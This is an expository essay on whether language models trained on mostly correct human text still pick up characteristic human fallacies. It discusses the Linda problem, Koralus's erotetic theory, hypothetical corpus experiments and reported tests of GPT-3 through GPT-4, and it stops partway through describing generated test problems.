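# Whether language models trained on mostly correct human reasoning still learn human fallacies

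## Why mostly correct text does not settle the question

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, nearly all of it written by people. People usually reason well, but they make certain mistakes so regularly that psychologists can predict which wrong answer a group of students will choose. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) argued in *Humans in Humans Out* that language models should pick up these mistakes even from text in which correct judgments vastly outnumber wrong ones. Their reason comes from Koralus's theory of human thought, in which the same process produces both correct and wrong judgments.

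A language model that imitates text in which 95 percent of the reasoning is right should be right about 95 percent of the time across the text as a whole. But a fallacy occurs in a particular kind of problem, and the overall average is a poor guide to accuracy on any one kind.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next in the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as estimating a distribution. If p is the distribution that the training text comes from and p̂ is the model's version of it, pretraining lowers the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from p. That average is lowest when p̂ equals p. So if 70 percent of writers who reach a certain point continue one way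 and 30 percent another, the ideal pretrained model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, regardless of which is correct.

No real model reaches this ideal, but a pretrained model's confidence in an answer is a fairly good guide to how likely the answer is to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) sampled many answers to each question from models that had only been pretrained. They grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In a perfectly calibrated model, answers with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time, and the pretrained models came close to this when they replied in a word or a sentence. They propose that pretraining usually removes simple errors in a model's confidence because correcting them is an easy way to lower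 the training loss.

After the original training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples or human ratings, and its answers drift away from the frequencies of the original text. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration broke after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred answers. It also broke when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after fine-tuning on instructions. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percent on average, while a standard measure of calibration error rose by 13.1 percent. Kalai and colleagues note that fine-tuning also removes some of what a model has copied, including common misconceptions. A fallacy in a finished chatbot may therefore come from either the original training or fine-tuning, and a chatbot without the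 fallacy may have had it before fine-tuning.

### What counts as a characteristic fallacy

The standard example is the Linda problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In it, 142 undergraduates read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then chose which was more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 85 percent chose it, and reversing the order of the options made no difference.

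Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer breaks no rule. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had another 119 students rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read it that way. Even so, 82 percent rated the longer description higher. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description fit her better. Training in statistics helps, as 36 percent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake on the rating version.

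Judging by resemblance often works because, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, typical things are generally also frequent. The typical summer day is warm and sunny, and so are most summer days. The habit fails on the Linda problem but gives good answers to many everyday questions, which is why it is plausible that someone could learn the fallacy from correct judgments.

Here, a characteristic human fallacy means a specific wrong answer that most people give to a certain kind of problem. This excludes random errors. For example, people who multiply 1,241 by 123 in their heads will often get it wrong, but they will make different mistakes, so most of them won't give the same wrong answer.

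False facts are not fallacies either, since someone can believe one and reason from it without error. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) put questions about popular misconceptions to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and it answered that cracking one's knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis. They call a false answer that is likely in the training text an "imitative falsehood". They contrast it with failures to learn the text well enough, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to the multiplication above (the product is 152,643). As a model fits its text more closely, its arithmetic should improve, but its imitative falsehoods should become more common. In their tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful.

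In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) make the usual distinction between social biases, which concern things like gender, ethnicity and economic status, and cognitive biases, which concern how people handle information. Linda's story involves a stereotype, but people can commit the conjunction fallacy without one. In October 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people about a future Wimbledon final involving the tennis champion Björn Borg, and 72 percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set.

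### A corpus of 1,000 passages

A training text might contain 1,000 passages, each working through one problem. Of these, 950 cover ordinary problems, and 10 of them give a wrong answer. The other 50 cover a deceptive kind of problem, such as the Linda problem, and 40 of them give the same characteristic wrong answer.

| Kind of problem | Passages | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 10 | about 1% |
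| Deceptive | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Text can be 95 percent correct overall and still give wrong answers to deceptive problems 80 percent of the time. A model that imitates this text perfectly, answering each kind of problem with the same frequencies, also gets deceptive problems wrong 80 percent of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer, as many do when a user turns off the randomness in their output, gets every ordinary problem right and every deceptive one wrong.

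That last result depends on the 40 wrong passages all giving the same answer. If they were spread evenly over eight different wrong answers, each wrong answer would appear five times and the right answer ten times, so the model that gives the most common answer would always be right. Such a model tends to repeat an error only when many writers make the same one.

Nobody has a table like this for a real training corpus, but models' test results show a similar gap between kinds of problem. Avena and colleagues tested eight recent models, each with and without written-out reasoning, on 50 standard probability exercises and 20 that they had chosen because intuition misleads people on them. Average accuracy was 96 percent on the standard exercises and 59 percent on the others, where the best result was 84 percent. The average over all 70 exercises is about 85 percent, which doesn't show this gap.

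A correct answer to a famous puzzle such as the Linda problem is weak evidence that a model avoids the fallacy, because the training text contains many passages that explain the answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a model named Jev, reports that Jev answered the original Linda problem correctly in all 500 trials but was wrong in all 500 trials of an edited version with the same logic. Avena and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on average when they disguised well-known paradoxes, although some of the stronger models recognised the disguised versions. One of their disguised problems resembles the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant does better to switch doors, but they had changed it so that staying is right. Several models answered "switch". A model trained on entirely correct text can make this error by applying a memorised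 answer where it does not belong.

### Three ways for a fallacy to reach a model

According to the copying explanation, models reproduce fallacies because their training text contains fallacious answers. Kalai and colleagues describe this as "garbage in, garbage out". The explanation also covers human ratings. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists biased raters, alongside pretraining text, as a cause of bias in models.

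Koralus and Wang-Maścianica favour the shared-process explanation. On their account, a model that learns to approximate people's correct judgments learns the process behind them, and this process produces fallacies when applied to deceptive problems. The model therefore doesn't need fallacious passages in its training text to reproduce human fallacies.

Another possibility is the shortcut explanation, that the error comes from how the model learns and only happens to look human. Flawless training data does not prevent such errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Whether the sentence is "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", the model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Across the two sentences it errs at least half the time,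 however good its training text. That error does not look human, but other cases are closer. Song and colleagues attribute some sensitivity to the order of information to the design of current models, which process each word using only the words before it. People are also sensitive to order, presumably for other reasons.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 were told about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits as a currency, since 12 is more than 11. The models still favoured Tenits. This looks like the human habit of following the crowd, but the people described in the prompt had chosen rationally.

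Suppose someone deletes the 40 fallacious passages and the 10 slips on ordinary problems from the corpus of 1,000. That leaves 940 correct passages on ordinary problems and 10 correct passages on deceptive ones. If copying is the only cause of the fallacy, the fallacy disappears, because a perfect imitator of the remaining text is always right. If the shared-process explanation is correct, the fallacy survives, though perhaps in weaker form, because the model can still learn the process from the 940 passages and only 10 count against it. A shortcut would also survive, since it didn't depend on the deleted passages.

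The 10 remaining passages make the test harder to interpret, so a cleaner version deletes all 50 passages on deceptive problems, both right and wrong. A model trained without them may still get such problems wrong, but the copying explanation gives no reason to expect its errors to match the answer people give. The shared-process explanation predicts that the model will give that answer. The shortcut explanation predicts whatever answer the shortcut produces, which may match the human answer on only some types of problem.

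If a fallacy survives after examples of it are deleted from the training text, that can be evidence against copying, but the fallacy may still come from either a process the model learned from people or a shortcut. Telling these two apart takes other evidence. Researchers can check whether the model's errors match people's across many types of problem, including the conditions under which people stop making them. They can also train a model only on correct text that didn't come from human reasoning, such as the output of a logic program. If that model still commits the fallacy, a process learned from people cannot be the cause there.

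Deciding which passages to delete is also harder than it seems. An article reporting that 85 percent of students failed the Linda problem is correct, but it still contains the wrong answer. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested something close to this with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. They showed the models summaries of three scientific reviews, which put the weight of a loss at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times that of a gain. The strength of the bias in the summary predicted its strength in the models' own choices about gambles, even where the text described loss aversion as a bias. This evidence is limited because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, and reading a text in a prompt is not the same as training on it. Still, a strict test of the copying explanation would have to remove accurate reports of fallacies along with the fallacies.

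### Error rate and fallacy share

Experiments on this question report two different quantities. The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. The fallacy share is the share of the wrong answers that match a predicted human fallacy:

fallacy share = predicted fallacies ÷ all wrong answers

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, but call the measure the "fallacy rate". In their tests, this rate rose with the models' general ability, while the proportion of correct answers showed no such trend.

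The two models from the invented example both have an error rate of 5 percent, but their fallacy shares differ. Given the same mix of 1,000 problems, the perfect imitator makes 10 slips on ordinary problems and commits 40 fallacies on deceptive ones, a fallacy share of 80 percent. The model that always gives the most common answer makes no slips and commits 50 fallacies, a share of 100 percent.

A model's fallacy share can rise without the model committing more fallacies. Suppose an older model gets 60 of 100 problems wrong, and 15 of those errors are predicted fallacies, for a fallacy share of 25 percent. A newer model gets only 20 wrong, including the same 15, so its share is 75 percent. The share rose because the newer model makes 40 fewer errors of other kinds. Multiplying error rate by fallacy share gives how often a model commits a fallacy, which is 15 percent of problems for both models.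 The share also becomes less reliable as models improve. If a model makes only four errors on a test, one more or one fewer fallacy among them changes its share by 25 points.

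## The argument that fallacies can be learned from correct reasoning

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica make their argument in one short section of their paper. It has four steps:

1. In people, the same process produces both correct judgments and characteristic fallacies.
2. A model that trains on human text comes to approximate that process.
3. The better the approximation, the more closely the model matches people, in their mistakes as well as their successes.
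4. The fallacies should therefore appear even if correct judgments vastly outnumber wrong ones in the text.

They included the last point because they assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT with some care to produce correct, high-quality answers. The claim about people is psychological, and Koralus's theory of reasoning supports it in detail. They say much less about why training on text should capture the process that produced the text.

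### The erotetic theory

In *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* ("erotetic" means "relating to questions"), Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013) proposed that people treat some of what they hear as raising a question and then take what comes next as the strongest possible answer to it. Leaving the question open is uncomfortable because people have to keep several possibilities in mind, so they try to answer it quickly.

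Koralus and Wang-Maścianica illustrate this with a hand of cards. The hand holds either an ace and a queen or a king and a jack, and it may hold other cards too. One of the cards is an ace. Most people conclude that there is also a queen. This is a mistake, because a hand with an ace, a king, a jack and no queen fits both statements.

According to the theory, people reach this conclusion in three steps. They first treat the "or" statement as a question with two possible answers, written {AQ, KJ}. Each item is one alternative, and its letters stand for cards that are in the hand together. They then hear that there is an ace and treat this as the answer. AQ contains an ace and KJ does not mention one, so they drop KJ. This leaves only AQ, which includes a queen.

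In the formal version, an alternative is a set of simple statements and a question is a set of alternatives. Given a question Γ and an answer δ that consists of a single alternative, the reasoner keeps

{γ ∈ Γ : γ ∩ δ ≠ ∅}

The reasoner keeps only the alternatives that share something with the answer, or all of them if none do, and then adds the answer to each one kept. The fallacy comes from dropping KJ, an alternative that leaves open whether there is an ace.

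Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, gave 120 people four card problems of this form, and between 90 and 94 percent made the predicted mistake on each. They also gave the same people four similar problems in which the second statement ruled a card out, such as "There isn't an ace". Only 13 or 14 percent drew an invalid conclusion on those, so the participants were not simply careless.

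The same steps produce modus ponens, one of the most basic valid inferences. For example, people are told that if there is an ace in the hand, there is a king, and then that there is an ace. They take the "if" statement as a question with two alternatives, either an ace and a king (AK) or no ace (not-A). "There is an ace" matches only AK, so they correctly conclude that there is a king.

Now suppose the second statement is "There is a king" instead. It also matches only AK, so people conclude that there is an ace. But the hand could contain a king without an ace, so this is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent. Daniel Hoek gives this analysis in *Review of Philipp Koralus' Reason and Inquiry* (2023). People understand the first statement the same way and take the same step in both cases, but whether they reach a correct conclusion or commit a fallacy depends on which card the second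 statement mentions.

The theory also explains why some valid inferences are hard. "John or Mary will come" and "John won't come" together imply that Mary will come. Yet Koralus and Mascarenhas cite findings that people accept this inference less often than the fallacy in the card problem. "John won't come" matches neither alternative, so the reasoner adds it to both and still has two alternatives. In one of them, John both comes and doesn't come, and the reasoner needs an extra step to notice the contradiction and remove that alternative.

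### Further questions and erotetic equilibrium

People can avoid the card fallacy by asking themselves a further question before they use the second statement: is there an ace? AQ already contains one, so it stays as it is. KJ leaves the matter open, so it splits into AKJ and a hand with a king and a jack but no ace. "There is an ace" now rules out only the hand without an ace. AQ and AKJ both remain, and only one of them has a queen, so the queen no longer follows. (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's text has "king" at this point, a slip for "queen".)

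Asking the same question does not change the conclusion of modus ponens. AK already contains an ace and not-A already excludes one, so neither splits. Asking about the king would split not-A into a hand with a king and a hand without one, but "There is an ace" rules out both, so the conclusion still follows.

| Inference | Alternatives at first | Left after the second statement | Left if the reasoner first asks a further question |
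|---|---|---|---|
| Card problem: AQ or KJ; there is an ace | AQ, KJ | AQ, so there is a queen (invalid) | AQ, AKJ: the queen does not follow |
| Modus ponens: if A then K; there is an ace | AK, not-A | AK, so there is a king (valid) | AK: the king still follows |
| Affirming the consequent: if A then K; there is a king | AK, not-A | AK, so there is an ace (invalid) | AK, K without A: the ace does not follow |

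A conclusion is in erotetic equilibrium if the reasoner would still reach it whatever further questions came up. The conclusion that there is a king, in the modus ponens example, is in equilibrium, but the conclusion that there is a queen, in the card problem, is not. Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that reasoners who ask about every simple statement in the premises before incorporating each premise draw only logically valid conclusions.

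Asking that many questions strains memory. In the card problem, asking about all four cards turns the original two alternatives into seven, one for each combination of those cards that fits the first statement. Koralus and Mascarenhas estimate that people can keep at most five to seven alternatives in mind. People therefore tend to skip the questions, and in many everyday situations they still reach the right answer.

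### Premise order and the Linda problem

The theory predicts that the order of the statements matters. Suppose people hear first that there is an ace, and then that the hand contains either an ace and a queen or a king and a jack. The first statement can't serve as an answer because no question has been raised yet. The "or" statement can't either, because its two alternatives have nothing in common. The reasoner therefore combines the two statements, which gives {AQ, AKJ}, and it does not follow that there is a queen.

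When Mascarenhas and Koralus gave the problems to another 120 people in this reversed order, between 81 and 84 percent still committed the fallacy. The theory predicted a drop, and the drop of about ten points was statistically significant, but it was small given that the theory's default procedure doesn't lead to the fallacy at all in this order. They tentatively suggest that many people see that nothing follows and then reconsider the statements in the other order.

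The Linda problem works in a similar way. Hoek describes people as using the description of Linda to choose between two alternatives, "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller". The description supports her being a feminist but not her being a bank teller, so people favour the alternative that includes "feminist". Koralus and Wang-Maścianica give a similar example in which a maths genius who is also an athletic outdoorswoman seems more likely to be a computer scientist and a climber than to be a climber.

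In the card problem, the word "ace" appears in both statements. The description of Linda never mentions feminism, so people must connect it to feminism from what they already know. *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction* (Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas, 2022) links the two fallacies through confirmation, which is how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Suppose that, before reading the description, someone thinks there is a 2 percent chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 0.2 percent chance that she is a feminist bank teller. After reading it, they revise the chances to 1 percent and 0.8 percent. The description has halved the first and quadrupled the second, but "bank teller" is still more probable. People who choose the alternative that gained the most support will commit the fallacy.

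### One process or many heuristics

Kahneman and Tversky explained such errors by heuristics, rules of thumb that people use in place of a harder calculation. Judging Linda by resemblance is one heuristic, and on this account other fallacies come from other heuristics. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica contrast their own view with accounts like this, which attribute the mistakes to special-purpose shortcuts rather than to the process behind ordinary good judgment.

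The best evidence for a single process is that the erotetic theory predicted previously unreported fallacies. Koralus and Mascarenhas told 20 people that John and Mary will come to a party, or Bill and Sue will. All 20 accepted that if John comes, Mary will too, although John could come with Bill and Sue instead. Mascarenhas and Koralus then replaced "or" with "some". They told 977 people, in deliberately unfamiliar terms, that some firmicute produces endospores and that clostridium is a firmicute. About 40 percent accepted fallacious conclusions such as that clostridium produces endospores. Reversing the order of the premises again reduced the error.

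Hoek finds the similarity between these fallacies convincing but doubts that the theory unifies all human reasoning. The theory adds new machinery for each new kind of problem and needs particular assumptions to fit each example to the pattern. For example, Koralus uses more than one interpretation of "if" to cover different inferences. An account of the decoy effect, in which an option that nobody wants makes another look better, starts from the question of which magazine subscription is best. Shoppers notice that print and online access together cost the same as print alone, and this matches only the alternative in which the combined offer is best. They then reject a cheaper online-only subscription without comparing it with the combined offer. The explanation works, but it depends on choosing that question and those alternatives.

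Part of the card fallacy may also come from a sensible reading of the word "or". In *Question-answer dynamics in deductive fallacies without language*, Chung, Bade and colleagues (2022) point out that people may take "an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack" to mean that the hand has one pair and neither card of the other. On that reading, it does follow that a hand with an ace also has a queen.

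To separate reasoning from reading, researchers posed the same problem using water pipes. Water could get through if both gates on the left were open or if the single gate on the right was. After seeing that water was flowing and that one of the left gates was open, 19 percent of viewers wrongly said the other left gate must be open too. In a second layout, where closed gates blocked the water, 42 percent made the corresponding mistake. With spoken or written problems, the figure is about 85 percent. People therefore make some of these errors even without language, but the wording seems to account for much of the problem.

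Other theories also trace fallacies to a general process. *Disjunctive illusory inferences and how to eliminate them* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2009) describes the theory of mental models, in which people picture the possibilities where statements hold, including what is true but leaving out what is false. This theory also predicts systematic errors. In *Reasoning with alternatives as Bayesian confirmation*, Sablé-Meyer, Guerrini and Mascarenhas argue that people often pick whichever option best explains the information they have, and that this accounts for several errors psychologists had attributed to resemblance. The argument about language models could rest on any of these theories.

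The argument could survive even if the heuristics view is right. Judging by resemblance often works, so a model might learn that heuristic from correct text. The argument requires each fallacy to share its source with some correct judgments. If all these fallacies had a single source, we could make the stronger prediction that a model that learns one should tend to learn the others. With separate heuristics, a model could learn only some of them.

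### Why would a model learn the human process?

The hardest objection to the argument is that training on correct answers may not lead a model to learn the human process rather than valid logic. Both give the right answer to every problem in the invented corpus's 940 correct passages on ordinary problems. They disagree only on deceptive problems, which those passages don't include. If correct answers fit both equally well, something else must make a model learn the human process. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which of several explanations is right.

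Koralus and Wang-Maścianica write of training a system "to approximate the dynamics of common sense thinking", which assumes that the system learns the process of thinking and not only its results. Training does not guarantee this, even in much simpler networks. In *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026), ten small networks that started from different random values fitted the same error-free data equally well, but made different predictions outside the range they had trained on. Language is far more complicated than the one-dimensional curves in that experiment, but the problem is the same. Kalai and colleagues likewise list questions that differ substantially from the training text as a source of language models' errors. Their example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

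However, networks are more likely to learn some of the rules that fit their data than others. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) notes that networks can memorise random labels, yet often do well on new examples when the labels are real. It attributes the difference to the combination of the network's design, the data and the training method. A model could therefore have a built-in bias towards one process over another. The argument needs a reason to think that this bias favours the human process.

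One possible reason is that the human process is simpler. It needs only two alternatives for the card problem, while the fully careful version needs seven, and the number can double with each further statement the reasoner asks about. If training favours rules that take little computation, a model might learn the human shortcut, especially when the more demanding rule has no benefit on the training text.

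But a rule that takes little processing to apply can be complicated to state. The rules of basic logic fit on a page, whereas Hoek complains that single definitions take up half a page by the later chapters of Koralus's book. It is also unclear whether a rule that takes little processing for a person takes little for a network, which does not have the same limit of five to seven alternatives. Some rules are even simpler than the human process. A model could give the human answer to the card problem by finding the half of the "or" statement that repeats a word from the second statement and copying the rest of that half. This would be a shortcut in the sense of the previous section and would not involve questions or answers.

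A better reply is that text contains much more than answers. A pretrained model learns to predict every word, and those words also reflect the order in which writers present facts and which possibilities they mention. Two reasoning processes that always produce the same answers can still differ in both respects. If people find it easier to conclude that Mary will come when they already know that John won't, writers may tend to put the fact about John first. If people rarely consider an ace alongside a king and a jack, that possibility will rarely appear in what they write. Valid logic does not explain these habits, so a model that learns the human process could predict the text better than one that learns only valid logic.

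Conversation is a more specific example of correct reasoning that could teach a fallacy. Chung and colleagues note that many unrelated languages use the same word or word part for "or" and for forming questions. They also describe the second statement in such problems as the kind of hint a cooperative speaker gives to help a listener answer a question. Suppose a friend says that Ann took the car to the airport or Ben took the bike to the station, then adds, "Ann took the car." The listener can reasonably conclude that Ann went to the airport, because the friend probably wouldn't have mentioned the car otherwise. From many such exchanges, all of them correct, a model could learn to treat the next fact as settling the question. It would then do the same in a logic puzzle, where the second statement isn't necessarily meant as a hint.

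This makes it plausible that a model could learn the card fallacy from correct text, but it does not show that every model will, or that the same holds for every fallacy. The reply is strongest for fallacies that grow out of ordinary conversation, and the experiment with water pipes suggests that some of people's errors have other sources. Text also contains examples of careful reasoning, as when mathematicians check every case or lawyers look for a possibility the other side overlooked. On the erotetic theory, these writers use the same basic process but ask more questions, so a model that learns the process could also learn to use it with more questions. Whether it did so on a deceptive problem would depend on which other problems it treated as similar.

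In a real corpus, fallacious passages could also lead a model to learn the human process rather than valid logic. Even a few would be evidence for the human process, since only that process predicts them. Accurate reports of biases, such as those that Yechiam and Tarabeih tested, may have a similar effect. The fallacy would then come partly from copying and partly from a shared process, and correct examples alone would not explain it.

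### What would count against the argument

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica speculate that training on more human text of the usual kind will not easily remove the fallacies, because that text contains the same patterns of thought. Their view would be weakened if models trained on more such text improved at everyday judgment while committing fewer human fallacies. The comparison should use models that have only been pretrained, since fine-tuning can remove or add fallacies. They do expect correct solutions to deceptive problems to help, and propose generating many of them for training. Such examples would favour valid logic in exactly the cases where it differs from the human process.

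They also predict that prompts which make a model consider broader questions should reduce its fallacies. If these prompts worked no better than a general instruction to reason carefully, the benefit would not be evidence of erotetic reasoning. The evidence from premise order also has another possible explanation. Richardson and colleagues found that reversing the premises reduced fallacies in many models, as the theory predicts, but models process text in order and may be sensitive to it for other reasons. Although the team included Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, it did not claim a causal mechanism. It noted that stronger models might have been trained on more fallacious human reasoning, or that fine-tuning on human ratings might have made models reason more alike.

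Evidence that models are more biased than people does not support the argument either. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that models often reproduce human biases in exaggerated form. A perfect imitator would commit each fallacy only as often as people do, but copying alone can exaggerate a bias if the model always gives the most common answer.

The most direct test is still to train a model on correct human reasoning that includes no deceptive problems, and then give it some. If it solved them, or got them wrong in ways that people do not, it would not have learned the human process from the correct judgments. A single result like this would apply only to that model's design and training text. The same result across different designs, with text rich enough to show how people reason, would be much stronger evidence against the argument.

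## GPT-3 to GPT-4, then 38 models: tests built on the theory

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested their argument on models whose training text they could not inspect. In March 2023 they gave 61 problems to three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and checked whether the newer models came closer to the answers that the erotetic theory predicts for people. All three models are long out of date, but the results still matter because in one comparison the newer model committed more fallacies, which is a stronger finding than a rise in the fallacy share.

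### The 61 problems

The problems are the main examples from Koralus's book *Reason and Inquiry*, with some variations. They cover logic, probability and decisions, and include the Linda problem and the magazine subscriptions from the previous section. Experiments had already shown that people get many of them wrong. For others, the theory predicts an answer that nobody had yet tested. The set also contains problems that the theory predicts people will answer correctly.

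In one of the logic problems, some blue cards are textured and all square cards are blue. People tend to conclude that some square cards are textured, although the textured blue cards might all be round. In another, the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, four cards show E, C, 4 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with an E has a 4 on its other side. The answer is the E and the 5, because an E behind the 5 would break the rule, but most people leave out the 5.

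In one decision problem, someone has saved money for fun and can spend it on an entertaining video. People are more likely to buy the video when the alternative is described as "don't buy" than when it is described as saving the money for other purchases, even though not buying leaves them with the same money in both cases.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica posed each problem in two ways, each time in a new session. In the production condition, they gave the premises and asked what, if anything, follows. In the query condition, they stated the conclusion the theory predicts and asked whether it follows. They reworded some problems, partly because the models were reluctant to make recommendations and partly because the originals might have been common in the training text.

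The scoring was generous. A response counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, whatever reasons the model gave. This helped GPT-3, which often justified its answers with nonsense. On probability problems, the right method was enough, even if the arithmetic was wrong.

| Share of the 61 problems | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer produced | 56% | 48% | 64% |
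| Correct answer endorsed | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Predicted fallacy produced | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Predicted fallacy endorsed | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Fallacy share of wrong answers produced (calculated) | about 41% | about 63% | about 94% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from its figures for produced answers. For GPT-4 it is 34 ÷ 36.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced significantly more fallacies than GPT-3 (p = 0.014 and p = 0.0135, respectively), but did not differ from each other. No change in endorsed fallacies was significant, so the evidence that newer models commit more fallacies comes only from the condition in which they had to produce a conclusion themselves. GPT-4 produced significantly more fallacies than it endorsed, and Koralus and Wang-Maścianica note that people, too, often answer differently in the two formats. The only significant change in correct answers produced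 was the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (p = 0.035).

These p-values are modest evidence. The paper contains 27 comparisons between models, and one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance. Twelve did, so chance does not explain the overall pattern, but it could explain any one result near 0.014. The rise from 18 to 34 percent is also small in absolute terms, at about ten problems.

### Why the fallacy share rose

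The share of wrong answers that were predicted fallacies rose at both steps, but for different reasons. From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, fallacies became more common, while correct answers and other errors became rarer. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the rate of fallacies hardly changed and nearly all the other errors disappeared. Those other errors made up 26 percent of GPT-3's answers, 19 percent of GPT-3.5's and 2 percent of GPT-4's. All but about one of GPT-4's roughly 22 wrong answers were predicted fallacies.

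So the second step is a real case of the pattern in the invented example, where two models commit the same 15 fallacies. It is still informative, because whatever OpenAI changed between the two models removed almost every kind of error except the kind that people make. We would expect this if the model had learned those errors from people, since fitting human text more closely removes mistakes caused by a poor fit and keeps the ones that are in the text or in the thinking behind it. But we would expect it equally under the copying explanation and the shared-process explanation.

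The shared-process explanation also predicts that human-like correct answers will increase along with the fallacies. The answers the theory predicts, both right and wrong, rose from 49 percent of problems in GPT-3 to 61 percent in GPT-3.5 and 72 percent in GPT-4. Subtracting the fallacies leaves correct predicted answers at 31, 28 and 38 percent. The three-point drop from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 means little with 61 problems, but correct answers did not rise at the step where fallacies increased most.

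Koralus and Wang-Maścianica could not tell what caused the differences, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through more training, including fine-tuning on human feedback, and OpenAI had not published the details. The increase in fallacies might come from pretraining, as their argument requires, or from fine-tuning, if people rated fallacious answers highly.

They did find some answers that resembled the process in the theory. They told GPT-4 that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden, and then that Jane is kneeling by the fire. GPT-4 wrote that the first part of the first statement must be true, and concluded that Jane is looking at the TV. In the theory, this is the step in which people treat the second statement as choosing between the two alternatives. They rightly advise caution here, because a model's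 explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer.

### Turning premises into questions

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica predicted that broader questions would reduce a model's fallacies. To test this, they took the problems on which each model had committed a fallacy that follows from the theory's basic step, and posed them again with one of two instructions in front. The control instruction was to reason step by step. The theory-based instruction was to list the premises, turn each one into a question, treat the questions as possible alternatives, and then reason step by step with both lists.

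In the card problem from the previous section, this procedure turns "There is an ace" into "Is there an ace?", and asking that question prevents the fallacy.

| Model | Fallacies retested | Blocked by "step by step" | Blocked by the theory-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17 | 4 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 8 | 7 |

The theory-based prompt worked far better than the general instruction in GPT-3.5 (p = 0.0045) but no better in the other two models, so only the GPT-3.5 result supports the theory.

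Even that result has another possible explanation, because the theory-based prompt is a detailed procedure and the control is one short sentence. Listing the premises and tracking alternatives should help under any theory on which people overlook possibilities, including the theory of mental models. A better control would ask for the list of alternatives without turning anything into a question.

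The experiment also had no condition in which the models retried the problems without a new instruction. Every retested problem was one that the model had just got wrong, so if its answers vary between attempts, it would get some right on a retry anyway. This affects both columns of the table equally, so it cannot explain the difference between 4 and 14, but neither number measures how many fallacies the instruction itself removed.

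### 383 problems in invented settings

Sixty-one examples from a book is a small sample, and some of them may have been in a model's training data. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, addressed both problems by automatically generating new problems and giving them to 38 models from 11 developers. They used PyETR, a program that takes premises in a formal notation and computes what the theory predicts people will conclude.

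*ETR Case Generator*, the software that builds the problems, works by random search. It picks a simple problem from a small bank, such as modus ponens or the card fallacy, and alters it at random, for example by negating a statement or adding another alternative. It adds the result to a list of premises if the theory still predicts a non-trivial conclusion. When the list becomes too long, the program removes the last few premises and tries others, and after too many failures it starts again.

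Richardson and colleagues used problems with 4 to 11 simple statements in total. They kept a problem only if the theory predicted one definite conclusion, without an "or" in it, and that conclusion was a fallacy.

They then translated the problems into English using 12 themes, including alchemy, psychic powers and imaginary chemical elements. They chose the things and properties in each theme so that any combination made sense and a model couldn't use what it knows about the world. In one alchemy problem, the first premise is that either cosmic dust transmutes things and vital mercury bends time, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury affects spirits. The second premise is that cosmic dust grants immortality. The predicted fallacy is to conclude that vital mercury affects spirits. This problem has the same form as the one about the ace and the queen.

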